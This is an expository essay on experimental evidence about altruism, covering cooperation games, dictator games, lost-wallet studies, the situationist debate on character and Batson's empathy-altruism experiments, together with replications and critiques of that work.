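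In a questionnaire, 75 to 83 per cent of players in those three versions rated earning the most points as a stronger reason to cooperate than helping their partner. Their answers and choices are good evidence that players didn't need concern for others to cooperate when cooperating earned them more points. This doesn't show that the cooperators lacked concern, since Ruth and Martin would both cooperate in those versions.

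Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, point out another problem with such comparisons. A person who wants to cooperate with cooperators may defect if she has been paired with selfish people, or expects to be. In several experiments with 1,074 participants in all, they first had everyone play a single prisoner's dilemma and say what they would do if the other player cooperated. They classed the 44 per cent who would cooperate in return as prosocial and the rest as selfish. To get round the pairing problem, they then formed groups that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed, and had people play repeated games within their group.

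In the main experiment, the chance of another round was again too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation. Prosocial groups cooperated in 72 per cent of first rounds and selfish groups in 18 per cent. About half the members of the mixed groups were prosocial, so if both types had behaved as they did in separate groups, the mixed groups would have cooperated about 45 per cent of the time. They averaged 35 per cent, and by the end they cooperated little more than the selfish groups, so someone who saw only the later games would have concluded that nearly everyone was selfish.

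These groups knew how they had been formed, which might have encouraged the prosocial ones. But when Kölle and colleagues didn't tell participants how the groups were formed, prosocial groups still cooperated 68 per cent of the time and selfish groups 22 per cent. They also tried raising the chance of another round to a level at which selfish players could sustain cooperation. Selfish groups then cooperated 40 per cent of the time and prosocial groups 85 per cent. Strategy clearly matters, since selfish groups cooperated about twice as much when cooperation could benefit them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of group faced the same payoffs.

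But the prosocial players may not have cared about their partners. In a later task, participants put each of 50 balls into either a yellow urn, which paid them 4 cents a ball, or a blue one, which paid 2 cents. The instructions said the rule was to use the blue urn. Obeying helped nobody, but prosocial players obeyed more than the others did. So at least some of them may have been like Ines, and returned cooperation because they thought they should.

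Players also helped more often when helping gave their partner more relative to what they gave up, which hints at weak concern for others. In this experiment, repaying cooperation cost a player 10 euros and gave the partner 15, and 44 per cent did it. In the last round of Reuben and Suetens's game, players had to give up 11 points to give the partner 12, and only 21 per cent did. We would expect this difference if many people were like Nora, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

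### Dividing money with a stranger

The dictator game removes the strategic reasons for generosity more completely, because the other person can't do anything in return. People still give. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combined results from 616 versions and found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. Many economists took this as evidence of concern for others, but Clavien and Chapuisat observe that people who give up money in an experiment may be moved by empathy, a wish to uphold a norm, or a desire for some internal reward.

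John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how giving changes when people can also take money. Two people started with 5 dollars each, and one of them, the dictator, had another 5 dollars to share. In the usual version, where dictators could only give, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, 35 per cent gave something, and when they could take all 5 dollars, 10 per cent gave something. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar drop in giving in *Dictator Game Giving*.

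This is hard to explain if dictators care only about how much money each person ends up with. Suppose Nora would rather give a stranger a dollar than keep it. Adding the option to take a dollar from him shouldn't change that preference, and she has no obvious reason to prefer taking one. But the new option changes what the other choices mean. A dictator who keeps everything looks stingy if he could only give, but he may feel quite decent if he could also have taken the other person's money.

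Bardsley suspects that people in these experiments infer what they are supposed to do from the options available. A person handed 5 dollars and a form for recording how much she will give may reasonably think she is expected to give. People could be following norms or protecting their image, and these results make it hard to tell which. But List also ran a version in which both people first earned their money. About two-thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took, although taking would have been easy. A norm against taking what somebody else has worked for explains this well, whereas a purely strategic person would have taken the money.

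An experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009), described in *Reputation*, isolated concern for one's image more cleanly. Each dictator had 20 dollars to divide with a recipient who knew the dictator's identity. With a known probability, a computer would override the dictator's choice and give all the money to one of them. The recipient would learn how much he got, but not whether the dictator or the computer had decided.

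When the computer never intervened, more than half the dictators gave away 10 dollars. When there was at least a 50% chance that the computer would impose its own division, which left the other person nothing, most dictators also gave nothing. The other person would then probably blame the computer. In another version, the computer's division left the other person one dollar, and many dictators gave exactly one dollar so that their choice would look like the computer's.

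Many dictators evidently changed their choices because they wanted the other person to think well of them. A dictator who cared only about the other person's good would have had no reason to change, because his choice took effect only if the computer did not intervene, and the other person then got exactly what he had decided to give. An ordinary norm of equal sharing doesn't explain the change either, since an even split was just as fair when the computer might intervene. Other dictators kept giving even when they could have hidden a selfish choice, and the experiment does not show whether they cared about the other person, about fairness or about their opinion of themselves.

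### Choosing not to know

An experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) suggests that people also try to keep a good opinion of themselves. In the ordinary version, a dictator could choose either 6 dollars for himself and 1 for another person, or 5 dollars for each. About three-quarters chose 5 each.

In the second version, dictators still knew that they would get 6 dollars from the first option and 5 from the second, but they didn't know whether the other person would get 1 and 5, as before, or 5 and 1. Each was equally likely, and a dictator could find out which it was by clicking a button, at no cost. If it was 5 and 1, the first option was better for both people. About 44 per cent didn't click. Where the payoffs were the same as in the ordinary version, nearly two-thirds of dictators took the 6 dollars and left the other person with 1.

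Weak concern alone doesn't explain why people avoided the button. If Nora doesn't click, she takes the 6 dollars, and the other person gets 1 or 5 dollars, which averages 3. With her weights, this is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3, or 5.1. If she clicks, half the time she learns that she can take 6 dollars while the other person gets 5, which is worth 5.7 to her. The other half of the time she gives up a dollar so that they get 5 each, which is worth 5. Clicking is therefore worth 5.35 on average. Anybody who would have chosen the equal split when informed has a reason to click, if they care only about the money each person gets.

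A selfish dictator has no reason either to click or to avoid clicking. It is harder to explain why some dictators who would have shared if they had known preferred not to know. Not knowing lets them take the larger sum without seeing themselves as people who took it at someone else's expense. A colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is also avoids information, but about the burden of helping on himself rather than the harm to someone else of not helping.

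*Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants. On average, 40 per cent avoided the information, and people acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they had it from the start. Those who chose to look were about 7 points more likely to be generous than people who were given the information without asking. We wouldn't expect this last difference if people failed to click only out of laziness and lazy people were as generous as the rest. It suggests that the people who looked cared more, about the other person or about doing the right thing, and that some of the others were looking for an excuse.

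Some of the 40 per cent would have taken the larger sum anyway, some may have been in a hurry, and some may have wanted an excuse, so the figure doesn't show that 40 per cent of people deceive themselves. A drop of about 16 points means that at least that share of people would have acted altruistically with the information and didn't without it, but we can't identify them from the drop.

### When nobody knows it is an experiment

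All these dictators knew that they were taking part in research. In *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (2013), Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested how much this matters. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man gave people some casino chips, saying he was on his way to the airport and had no time to cash them. Another stranger, who was working with the researchers, stood nearby. In one version, the man also suggested sharing the chips with the stranger. Nobody shared any. People who were told that it was an experiment gave about as much as people do in a laboratory.

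The result is strong evidence against the idea that most people want to share any windfall with whoever happens to be there, but weaker evidence about concern for others in general. The stranger at the bus stop needed the chips no more than anyone else waiting there. Ruth might not think of sharing the chips, yet still run after the stranger if he dropped his wallet.

Generosity in the laboratory has some connection with what people do elsewhere. Dreber and colleagues cite a study by Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013), who sent people money in wrongly addressed envelopes months or years after they had played a dictator game. Those who had given more in the game were more likely to return the money. Winking and Mizer's result is evidence only about how much people give in ordinary life. An experiment may predict that amount poorly and still show which people are more generous.

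### Returning lost wallets

If people shared money only because researchers were watching, they should be less likely to return a lost wallet when it contains money. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at a bank, hotel, museum or other public place that he had found the wallet in the street, and left it with them. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money.

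On average, 40 per cent of the employees who received a wallet without money wrote to the owner, compared with 51 per cent of those whose wallet contained money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rates there were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Most people they surveyed had expected the rate to fall as the sum rose.

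Martin might hope for a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet, but the reward is unlikely to be as large as the money inside. He would also have to consider the risk of getting caught, since the person who left the wallet knew which employee had it. Cohn and colleagues examined whether this risk explained the result, for example by comparing places with and without security cameras, and found little evidence that it did.

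Nora's kind of concern doesn't explain the rise either. If she keeps the wallet, she gains each extra dollar at the owner's expense, and since she gives more weight to her own dollars, a fuller wallet should tempt her more. She might rightly think that the owner would miss the money more than she would enjoy it, but that would have to be true of a great many people to produce such a large rise.

Cohn and colleagues suggest that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. This fits both a concern for self-image and a norm against theft that applies more strongly to larger sums. The two are hard to tell apart because people who have accepted a norm usually think worse of themselves for breaking it.

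The key gives better evidence of concern for the owner. It was useless to the employee but valuable to the owner, so leaving it out of the wallet reduced the owner's loss without changing what the employee could gain. In the three countries where Cohn and colleagues tried this, employees were about 9 percentage points less likely to write to the owner when there was no key. Ruth similarly tried harder when the purse held the only photographs of the owner's brother. The wallet result isn't conclusive, because employees might instead have been following a norm of making more effort over things people badly need.

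Each employee in this study received only one wallet, so the increase from 40 to 51 per cent doesn't show how money would change any one person's behaviour. Perhaps 11 in every 100 employees wrote only because the wallet contained money. It is equally possible that the money led 16 to write who otherwise wouldn't have, and stopped five who would have returned an empty wallet. The average could therefore rise even if the money tempted some people as much as everyone expected.

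The study also measured only who sent an email. Yang and colleagues repeated it in Chinese cities (*Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement*, 2023) and found that many employees who never wrote had kept the wallet safe in case the owner came back. Where people expect the owner to come looking, an employee who sends no email may be honestly holding the wallet rather than stealing it.

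### The hurried seminarians

Helping sometimes changes a great deal even when the reward stays the same. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied 40 students at a theological seminary in Princeton. Each had to walk to another building to give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious men walk past an injured traveller and a third man stops to help, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

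Darley and Batson told some students that they were late, some that they were just in time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. Five of the eight with time to spare offered some help, as did ten of the 22 who were just in time and one of the ten who were late. The subject of the talk seemed to matter less. Among students who were going to talk about the parable, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others, but Darley and Batson couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Anthony Greenwald (1975) replied in *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* that, with so few students, this was no reason to conclude that the parable had no effect, and that the figures slightly favoured an effect.

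Strategy is a poor explanation of the difference, because nobody had offered the students anything for stopping in either case. But the students who were late had more reason not to stop, because they had promised to help other people and would keep them waiting. That would affect both Nora, who weighs the downsides of helping, and Ines, who would face two conflicting norms. A student who wanted to look kind might have been just as worried about looking unreliable.

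Darley and Batson noticed that several students who had hurried past the man in the doorway arrived looking anxious. They thought these students were torn between helping him and helping the experimenter who was relying on them, and that calling them callous would be wrong. Others may have been too rushed to take in what they had seen. In the terms of Kitcher's altruism profile, the hurry would then have reduced their discernment without changing their concern for people they knew to be in trouble.

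### Does anyone have a generous character?

Some philosophers have drawn a much larger conclusion from experiments like this. Gilbert Harman (1999), in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, argues that people explain far too much by character and far too little by circumstances, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris (2002) argues in *Lack of Character* that people do have stable traits, but that these are very narrow. A man may be reliably kind to colleagues when he is in a good mood, and this may tell us nothing about how he treats strangers when he is tired. The argument goes roughly as follows:

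1. If many people had a broad trait such as compassion, they would help reliably across many different situations that called for help.
2. Experiments show that small and morally unimportant differences between situations have a large effect on whether people help.
3. So few people, if any, have broad traits of this kind.

If this is right, Ruth's concern may not be a standing one. She may want the owner to get the purse back today for the owner's own sake, but she might lack that desire on another day because it is raining.

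The seminarians are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each was observed only once. Suppose each student has a fixed limit on how late he will let himself be to help a stranger. One would stop even if it made him 20 minutes late, another if it made him five minutes late, and a third only if he had time to spare. When they are all in a hurry, most walk past, and the average rate of helping falls steeply. Yet each student's limit is unchanged, and the first is still more helpful than the second. If we take the results from Darley and Batson's small samples at face value, 10 per cent would have stopped even when late, about 37 per cent wouldn't have stopped even with time to spare, and the remaining 53 per cent would have stopped only with time to spare.

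The anxious students who hurried past may still have had a standing concern for others, because a concern can persist when something outweighs it. A situationist who wanted to show that they had none would need a case in which people stop helping even though nothing has changed that could reasonably outweigh such a concern.

*Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1972) seemed to show that a trivial event could strongly affect whether people help. Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. When callers came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick the papers up, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't. Finding a dime doesn't make papers easier to pick up or give anyone a reason to ignore a stranger. If something so trivial could determine whether people help, character would explain little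 about helping. But Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy (1974) and James Weyant and Russell Clark (1977) tried to repeat the experiment and found no such effect. Doris's case doesn't depend on this experiment alone, but no other experiment made the point as clearly.

Another reply is that a single act is a bad measure of a trait. Situationists often cite *Studies in the Nature of Character*, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of thousands of schoolchildren in the 1920s by giving them chances to cheat in tests, lie and steal small sums. The average correlation between one kind of honesty test and another was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, so a child who copied answers was only slightly more likely than others to take money.

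The psychologist Seymour Epstein (1979), in *The Stability of Behavior*, argued that adding up many acts gives a different picture. If single tests have an average correlation of *r*, the totals from two sets of *k* tests should have a correlation of about

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.23 and ten tests in each set, this comes to 0.75. A child's honesty in ten situations would then predict her honesty in ten others well, even though her honesty in one situation is a weak predictor of her honesty in another.

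Doris accepts that totals are more predictable than single acts but doesn't think this saves the ordinary idea of character, because people want to know what someone will do in a particular case. He has a point. When George is frightened about his operation tonight, it is little comfort that Martin visits sick friends more often than average. But Olga, who has to choose a partner for ten years of Fridays, has good reason to care about the total.

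*Errors about Errors* (Gopal Sreenivasan, 2002) objects to how situationists count inconsistency. A child may see nothing dishonest in picking up coins that nobody seems to own. If she takes them but never cheats on a test, she has been inconsistent only by the experimenter's idea of honesty. To assess a trait fairly, we would need to observe a person more than once in situations that she herself recognises as calling for it.

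For *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior* (1994), Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a summer camp for several weeks. One child might be aggressive mostly when other children teased him, and another mostly when adults told him off. Each child's behavior changed with the situation, but for many of them the pattern of changes stayed much the same over time. Similarly, a woman who always helps her friends, but helps strangers only sometimes and never when she is late, may have a stable character. Doris could call this a collection of narrow traits, but if it all comes from one desire for other people to do well, which other concerns outweigh to different degrees, that desire needn't be narrow.

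Some differences between people also appear to carry over from one setting to another. In *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable* (2014), Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand had the same people play several games. Those who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in the rest, and to remain more generous than other players when they played again months later. The games had a good deal in common, so the study doesn't show that the same people would stop to help a man in a doorway. But the results make it hard to believe that helping depends only on the situation.

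Several motives could produce this kind of consistency. Ines returns every purse she finds, and a man who always wants to think well of himself may be generous for forty years. We would have to vary what happens to the person who needs help to find out whether someone's steady helpfulness comes from concern for others, as Cohn and colleagues did when they left the key out of some of the lost wallets.

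## Does empathy make people want another's good for its own sake?

Employees were less likely to write to a wallet's owner when the key was left out, but this finding could not show whether any of them cared about the owner for the owner's own sake. Daniel Batson and his collaborators spent four decades running experiments to test whether people ever care about others in this way. They started from an old idea, found in Thomas Aquinas and Adam Smith, that people help because another person's trouble moves them.

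Batson calls this response empathy, or empathic concern. It includes feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need. He separates it from personal distress, which means being upset or alarmed oneself. A nurse may feel compassion for a frightened patient without being afraid herself, and a visitor who faints at the sight of blood may feel no compassion for the person bleeding.

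Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy gives people an ultimate desire to benefit the person they feel it for. An egoist can agree that empathy makes people more likely to help, but argue that they do so to relieve their own distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* repeats John Aubrey's story that Hobbes, when asked why he had given money to a beggar, answered that easing the man's distress also eased his own.

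### Another way to get what an egoist wants

When a woman feels sorry for a stranger and helps him, he is better off, she can stop feeling bad about him, and nobody can blame her. Asking her which of these she wanted is little use, because she may not know. Batson instead sets up a situation in which she can get one of the selfish results without helping. If that result was all she wanted, she will take the easier way, but if she wanted the stranger to be better off, she will still have to help him.

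Each experiment of this kind tests only one selfish motive, so Batson had to test the possible motives one at a time. He also compared people who felt more empathy with people who felt less, because his hypothesis is about the motive that empathy adds. The hypothesis is consistent with people often helping for selfish reasons too.

John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) found that this added motive is directed at the particular problem that arouses empathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had people concentrate on one of two problems facing a young woman, and asked some of them to imagine how she felt. Those who imagined her feelings were more likely to help her, but only with the problem that had aroused their empathy. People who only wanted to cheer themselves up with a good deed could have helped with either problem.

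### Refusing a lonely student in secret

Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986), in *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*, tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. That fear alone would not explain why empathy increases helping, so the egoist has to add that people expect harsher judgement for ignoring someone they feel sorry for.

In the main experiment, female students believed the research was about how people form impressions. Each read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some to read objectively and attend to how Janet got her message across, and others to imagine how she felt. Each student then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean meeting Janet. They could refuse, or say how much time they would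 spend with her over the next month.

Half the participants could refuse in secret. They believed that nobody else would read Janet's notes, they filled in their questionnaires anonymously, and they returned their answer in a sealed envelope. Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. The other half knew that the experimenter would read the notes and see their answer, and that Janet would hear about a refusal.

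| | If helpers fear disapproval | If empathy makes them want Janet's good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less empathy, secret** | Little help | Little help | Less help |
| **Less empathy, open** | Little help | Little help | Less help |
| **More empathy, secret** | Little help | Much help | More help |
| **More empathy, open** | Much help | Much help | More help |

The predictions of the two explanations differ only in the third row, where the women who felt more for Janet still offered more time. In a first study, in which the researchers measured empathy without trying to change it, people who reported more empathy also offered more help when nobody could know. Fultz and colleagues concluded that fear of looking bad does not explain why empathy leads people to help.

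The experiment was small, and a replication had more mixed results. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) followed nearly the same procedure with 280 undergraduates, men as well as women, and published their plan beforehand. Neither the reading instructions nor the secrecy significantly affected how much time people offered, but people who reported more empathy offered more.

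That last finding is only a correlation. Kind people may both feel more empathy and help more, without the empathy causing the help. Participants were given different instructions at random to rule this out, but the instructions raised reported empathy by only about a third of a point. Each point of empathy went with roughly a third more time, so even if empathy caused all of that difference, the instructions should have increased the time by only about a tenth. A study of this size would probably miss such a small effect.

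In a 2022 draft, McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe wrote that their results did not fit well with the original ones. In the published article, they called their study a partially successful replication. Both descriptions seem fair. The new results weaken the claim that Fultz and colleagues had shown that empathy causes helping, but they don't support the egoist's explanation, since people offered about as much time in secret as in the open.

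Secrecy did matter to some people. McCauley and colleagues also asked participants how much they cared about showing others that they were moral. Those who cared a lot offered more time when others would know. People who strongly endorsed a principle of caring for those in need offered more in secret. The researchers take this as a sign of real concern for strangers. It is at least a sign of something besides vanity, but someone like Ines, who acts on principle, would do the same.

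### How strong is the link?

*Digital Altruists* (2018), a preregistered study by William McAuliffe and colleagues with 680 participants recruited online, provides the best recent evidence that empathy and helping go together. The researchers called their findings "unambiguously supportive" of the link, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The large sample matters because most of the older experiments had few participants, and many small psychological studies have failed to replicate.

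McAuliffe and colleagues also changed how psychologists interpret the older experiments. Asking people to imagine how a stranger feels may do little or nothing to increase their empathy, while asking them to stay objective lowers it. If so, the women who imagined Janet's feelings reacted much as they would have anyway, and the objective readers felt less empathy than they otherwise would have. The comparison still works, since one group felt more empathy than the other. But these results suggest that reading about a lonely stranger is often enough to arouse empathy.

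Other work from the same circle of researchers is less encouraging. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes three experiments in which 1,188 people learned by trial and error how to earn benefits for real people in need. Attempts to change their empathy, or whether others would judge them, had no effect on how they learned. In April 2026 Michael McCullough's laboratory listed a paper titled *State and trait empathy are positively correlated, albeit weakly, with prosocial learning*. Learning which of two buttons earns a benefit differs from giving up an afternoon to help someone, so these results don't contradict the link between empathy and helping. But they suggest that empathy may not improve everything people do for others.

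### Taking Elaine's shocks

Hobbes explained his gift to the beggar as a way to relieve his own discomfort at an unpleasant sight. Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) tested this kind of explanation in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Each of 44 women students watched another student, Elaine, on what seemed to be closed-circuit television but was a recording of an actress. Elaine appeared to receive painful electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. After the second trial, she told the assistant that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant suggested that the observer might take her place.

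The experimenters varied how easily the women could leave and how similar Elaine seemed to them. Some women could go home if they refused to take the shocks, while others would have to watch Elaine through eight more trials. Each woman had also read a questionnaire on values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, which the experimenters had written to match or contradict the woman's own answers. The questions included her favourite magazine and whether she would rather live in the town or the country. Batson expected the women to feel more empathy for someone similar, based on earlier work by Dennis Krebs. The percentages below are the shares of women who agreed to take the shocks.

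| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine was unlike her** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine was like her** | 91% | 82% |

If people help only to stop feeling bad, they should help less when they can simply leave. The women who had little in common with Elaine did help less in that case, and only 18 per cent offered to take shocks for her. Among the women who resembled her, 91 per cent offered when they could leave and 82 per cent when they had to keep watching. Each group had only 11 women, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person, which is too small to be meaningful, while the difference between 18 and 91 per cent is eight people.

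Several readers of *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, an online essay on these experiments, were surprised that preferences about magazines and where to live made such a large difference. One wondered whether the dissimilar Elaine had seemed so disagreeable that people were glad to leave her there. The questionnaire details make that unlikely, but similarity may well affect more than empathy. It might also make people feel more obliged to help, for example. Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments, with a different person in need and a different way of making escape easy or hard, which strengthens the case for his reading.

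### When the shocks hurt more

A later experiment had a different result. Batson, O'Quin and colleagues (1983) told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy were then less likely to help when they could easily leave, as the egoist had predicted.

This could happen to someone who really cared about Elaine. Nora, as before, gives her own points a weight of 0.7 and another person's 0.3. Suppose that taking mild shocks would be as bad for her as losing 5 points, and would spare the more sensitive Elaine a loss of 15. Nora counts her own loss as 3.5 and Elaine's as 4.5, so she takes the shocks even if she is free to leave. If the shocks are instead as bad for her as losing 12 points, she counts that loss as 8.4, so she leaves if she can. But if she would have to stay and watch, and watching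 would be as bad for her as losing 6 points, she counts refusing as 4.5 plus 4.2, or 8.7, so she takes the shocks.

Nora therefore looks like an altruist in the first experiment and an egoist in the second, although she cares about Elaine exactly as much in both. In the second, her wish to avoid pain outweighs her concern for Elaine. A selfish person would also want to avoid the painful shocks, so the second experiment is not evidence for or against altruism.

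Saying that concern was present whenever people helped, and outweighed whenever they didn't, could easily be used to explain away any result. As with Nora and the purse, we can test this by raising the other person's stake. If the shocks were twice as bad for Elaine, Nora would take her place even with the door open.

### What if she can't stop thinking about it?

Batson's reading of the shock experiment assumes that leaving would have ended the women's distress. Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein both questioned this in 1991. A woman who feels for Elaine may expect to keep picturing her all evening. If so, she would not expect leaving to bring relief, and a selfish wish for relief would give her a reason to take the shocks, just as concern for Elaine would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the question of whether readers would expect to forget their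 own mother's grave distress if they left her.

Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) answered with two experiments that varied how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy still went with helping when people expected to stop easily. In these situations, at least, the people who felt the most empathy did not seem to be helping in order to spare themselves troubling thoughts later.

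*Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone* describes an experiment that tested whether people help in order to feel proud. Participants expected to do a task that would save another person from shocks. Some did the task and saved her. Others learned that she would escape the shocks anyway, and either still did the task or had no chance to do it. If participants had wanted the credit, their mood should have risen only when their own work spared her, but it rose in all three cases. Ruth's reaction is similar when a neighbour offers to return the purse for her.

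One reader of the essay saw that an egoist could accept even this, because perhaps people value the enjoyment they get from knowing that somebody else is out of pain. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, some people who could help a young woman expected to hear afterwards how she was getting on, and others did not. If people help for the pleasure of good news, those who expect no news have less reason to help. In the other two, people heard that a person in need had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of improving, then chose whether to receive an update. If they were after that pleasure, they should have been keenest on an update when good news was likely. None of the results followed the predicted pattern.

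All these tests change what the helper believes will make her feel better. They would therefore not detect a self-interested motive in Judith, the imagined mother who would go on assuming, whatever the evidence, that she can feel better only by helping her son.

### Whose good is it?

Robert Cialdini had a different objection. Melvin Lerner had suggested that when people feel for a victim, they are really picturing themselves in the same place, and that their kindness is for "our own sweet, innocent selves". *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) tested a version of this idea by measuring how far people felt at one with a person they might help. Participants chose which of seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, best pictured the relationship, and rated how readily they would call themselves and the other person "we".

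In three studies, this feeling of oneness predicted helping, and empathy seemed to add nothing once the researchers accounted for oneness. If people help others because they see themselves in those they help, altruism becomes harder to distinguish from egoism. Batson accepts that the distinction makes sense only if helpers see the other person as separate from themselves.

Batson and colleagues replied the same year, pointing out problems with the method. They ran two experiments that avoided these problems and found that empathy clearly did play a part in helping.

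The philosophical reply seems to me unnecessary to anyone who has looked closely at the circles.

Someone who picks an overlapping pair is saying that two people are close, not that they are one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of identity. Two copies of a newspaper are identical because they are exactly alike. A woman may be very different at 70 from how she was at 30, but she is the same person, which is why saving for her own old age is not altruism. Closeness would threaten altruism only if the helper thought that she and the person in need were one in this second sense, and none of the tests shows that anyone thought so. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that the identities merge conceptually, not physically.

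The shock experiment makes the stronger claim hard to believe. A woman who thought she was Elaine would have had little reason to take the shocks in Elaine's place, because she would have expected to feel them either way.

### God, norms and habits

Fultz and colleagues ensured that neither Janet nor the experimenter nor the professor would learn of a refusal to help. But many people believe that a supernatural being knows what they do and may punish them for it. If they also believe that God is angrier when they ignore someone they pity, they will help in secret for selfish reasons, and the experiment will not distinguish them from altruists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has systematically tested this explanation.

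The objection does need that second belief, because the women who had little in common with Elaine mostly went home, even though God could see them too. Comparing believers with people who expect no divine punishment would test the objection better than argument would. If empathy led both groups to help equally in secret, fear of God could not be the general explanation. But Batson's own research on Christians gives the objection some support. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he linked two common kinds of religiousness with more helping but judged the motive egoistic. The findings on a third kind were consistent with altruism but did not rule out other explanations.

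Ruling out every selfish explanation would not show that people are altruistic, because they can have ultimate desires that are neither selfish nor altruistic. For example, a participant may feel sorry for Janet and help her because she thinks people ought to befriend the lonely. Batson's term for acting for the sake of a moral principle is "principlism", and in 2011 he knew of no clear evidence for or against it as an ultimate motive. He had principles of justice in mind, but people may also act on any other rule of conduct that they learned from their culture and came to follow for its own sake. He did not design any of his experiments to rule out any of these norms as motives.

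Some of the results are still hard to explain with a simple norm. A rule that one should help people in trouble would apply to both of the young woman's problems in Dovidio's experiment, but empathy increased help with only one. A rule to do one's share does not obviously explain why people felt better when somebody was spared without their help. A defender of norms could propose a more detailed rule, such as a duty to respond to whatever suffering one has just been thinking about. That rule would fit the results, but it is hard to see who would have taught it to people.

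Habit is another possibility. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) argue that some helping comes from brain systems that don't work by pursuing goals. A habitual system repeats actions that have brought the person rewards before, even when there is no reward now. Another, which they call Pavlovian, produces responses that worked for our ancestors. Either might make someone help before they feel any desire for the other person's good. This is plausible for picking up a dropped glove, but less so for volunteering to replace a stranger in an electric-shock experiment. Few people can have had the chance to make a habit of that, though a general habit of agreeing to requests might be enough.

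### Infants who help

Very young children have had less time to learn norms or start worrying about their reputations. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room, unasked, to pick up a clothespin that an experimenter had dropped. They did so even when they had to leave a new toy or get round obstacles, or when their parents were not there. Nobody rewarded them, and some evidence suggests that rewarding children of about this age makes them less inclined to help. Chimpanzees also help spontaneously, to a limited extent.

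These experiments did much less than Batson's to exclude selfish motives. Adults have often smiled at and thanked an 18-month-old, who may have learned to hand things back because doing so usually pleased somebody. The experiments gave no reward, but a response learned through earlier rewards can continue for some time without them. The child may also hope for the experimenter's approval, which requires much less than the careful management of reputation that seems to develop later.

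Even if praise taught the child to help, she may now want the adult to have the clothespin for the adult's sake, like the girl who learned to share her toys. Watching her pick it up doesn't show whether she does, because a child who liked putting things back or enjoyed the game would pick it up too. To tell these motives apart, an experimenter would have to vary what the adult needed while keeping the game and the praise the same.

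### A feeling or a standing concern?

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the evidence, leaving altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this premature because fear of God, norms and habits also remain as possible explanations. Batson's conclusion is unproven, but it looks more defensible as a judgement of what is likely, because egoists have needed a different selfish motive for each experiment, while a single desire, for Elaine or Janet to be better off, fits most of the results. The weakest part of the case is now the claim that empathy causes the helping, because the careful repetition of the Janet experiment could not confirm it.

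If Batson is right that many of the women who took Elaine's shocks wanted her not to suffer, for Elaine's own sake, then psychological egoism is false, but it doesn't follow that any of them had a standing concern for strangers. Each woman encountered only one person in need, and chose within minutes of the experience that was supposed to arouse her empathy. Her concern may have been brief, like that of the passer-by who wants a crying woman to find her purse but soon forgets her.

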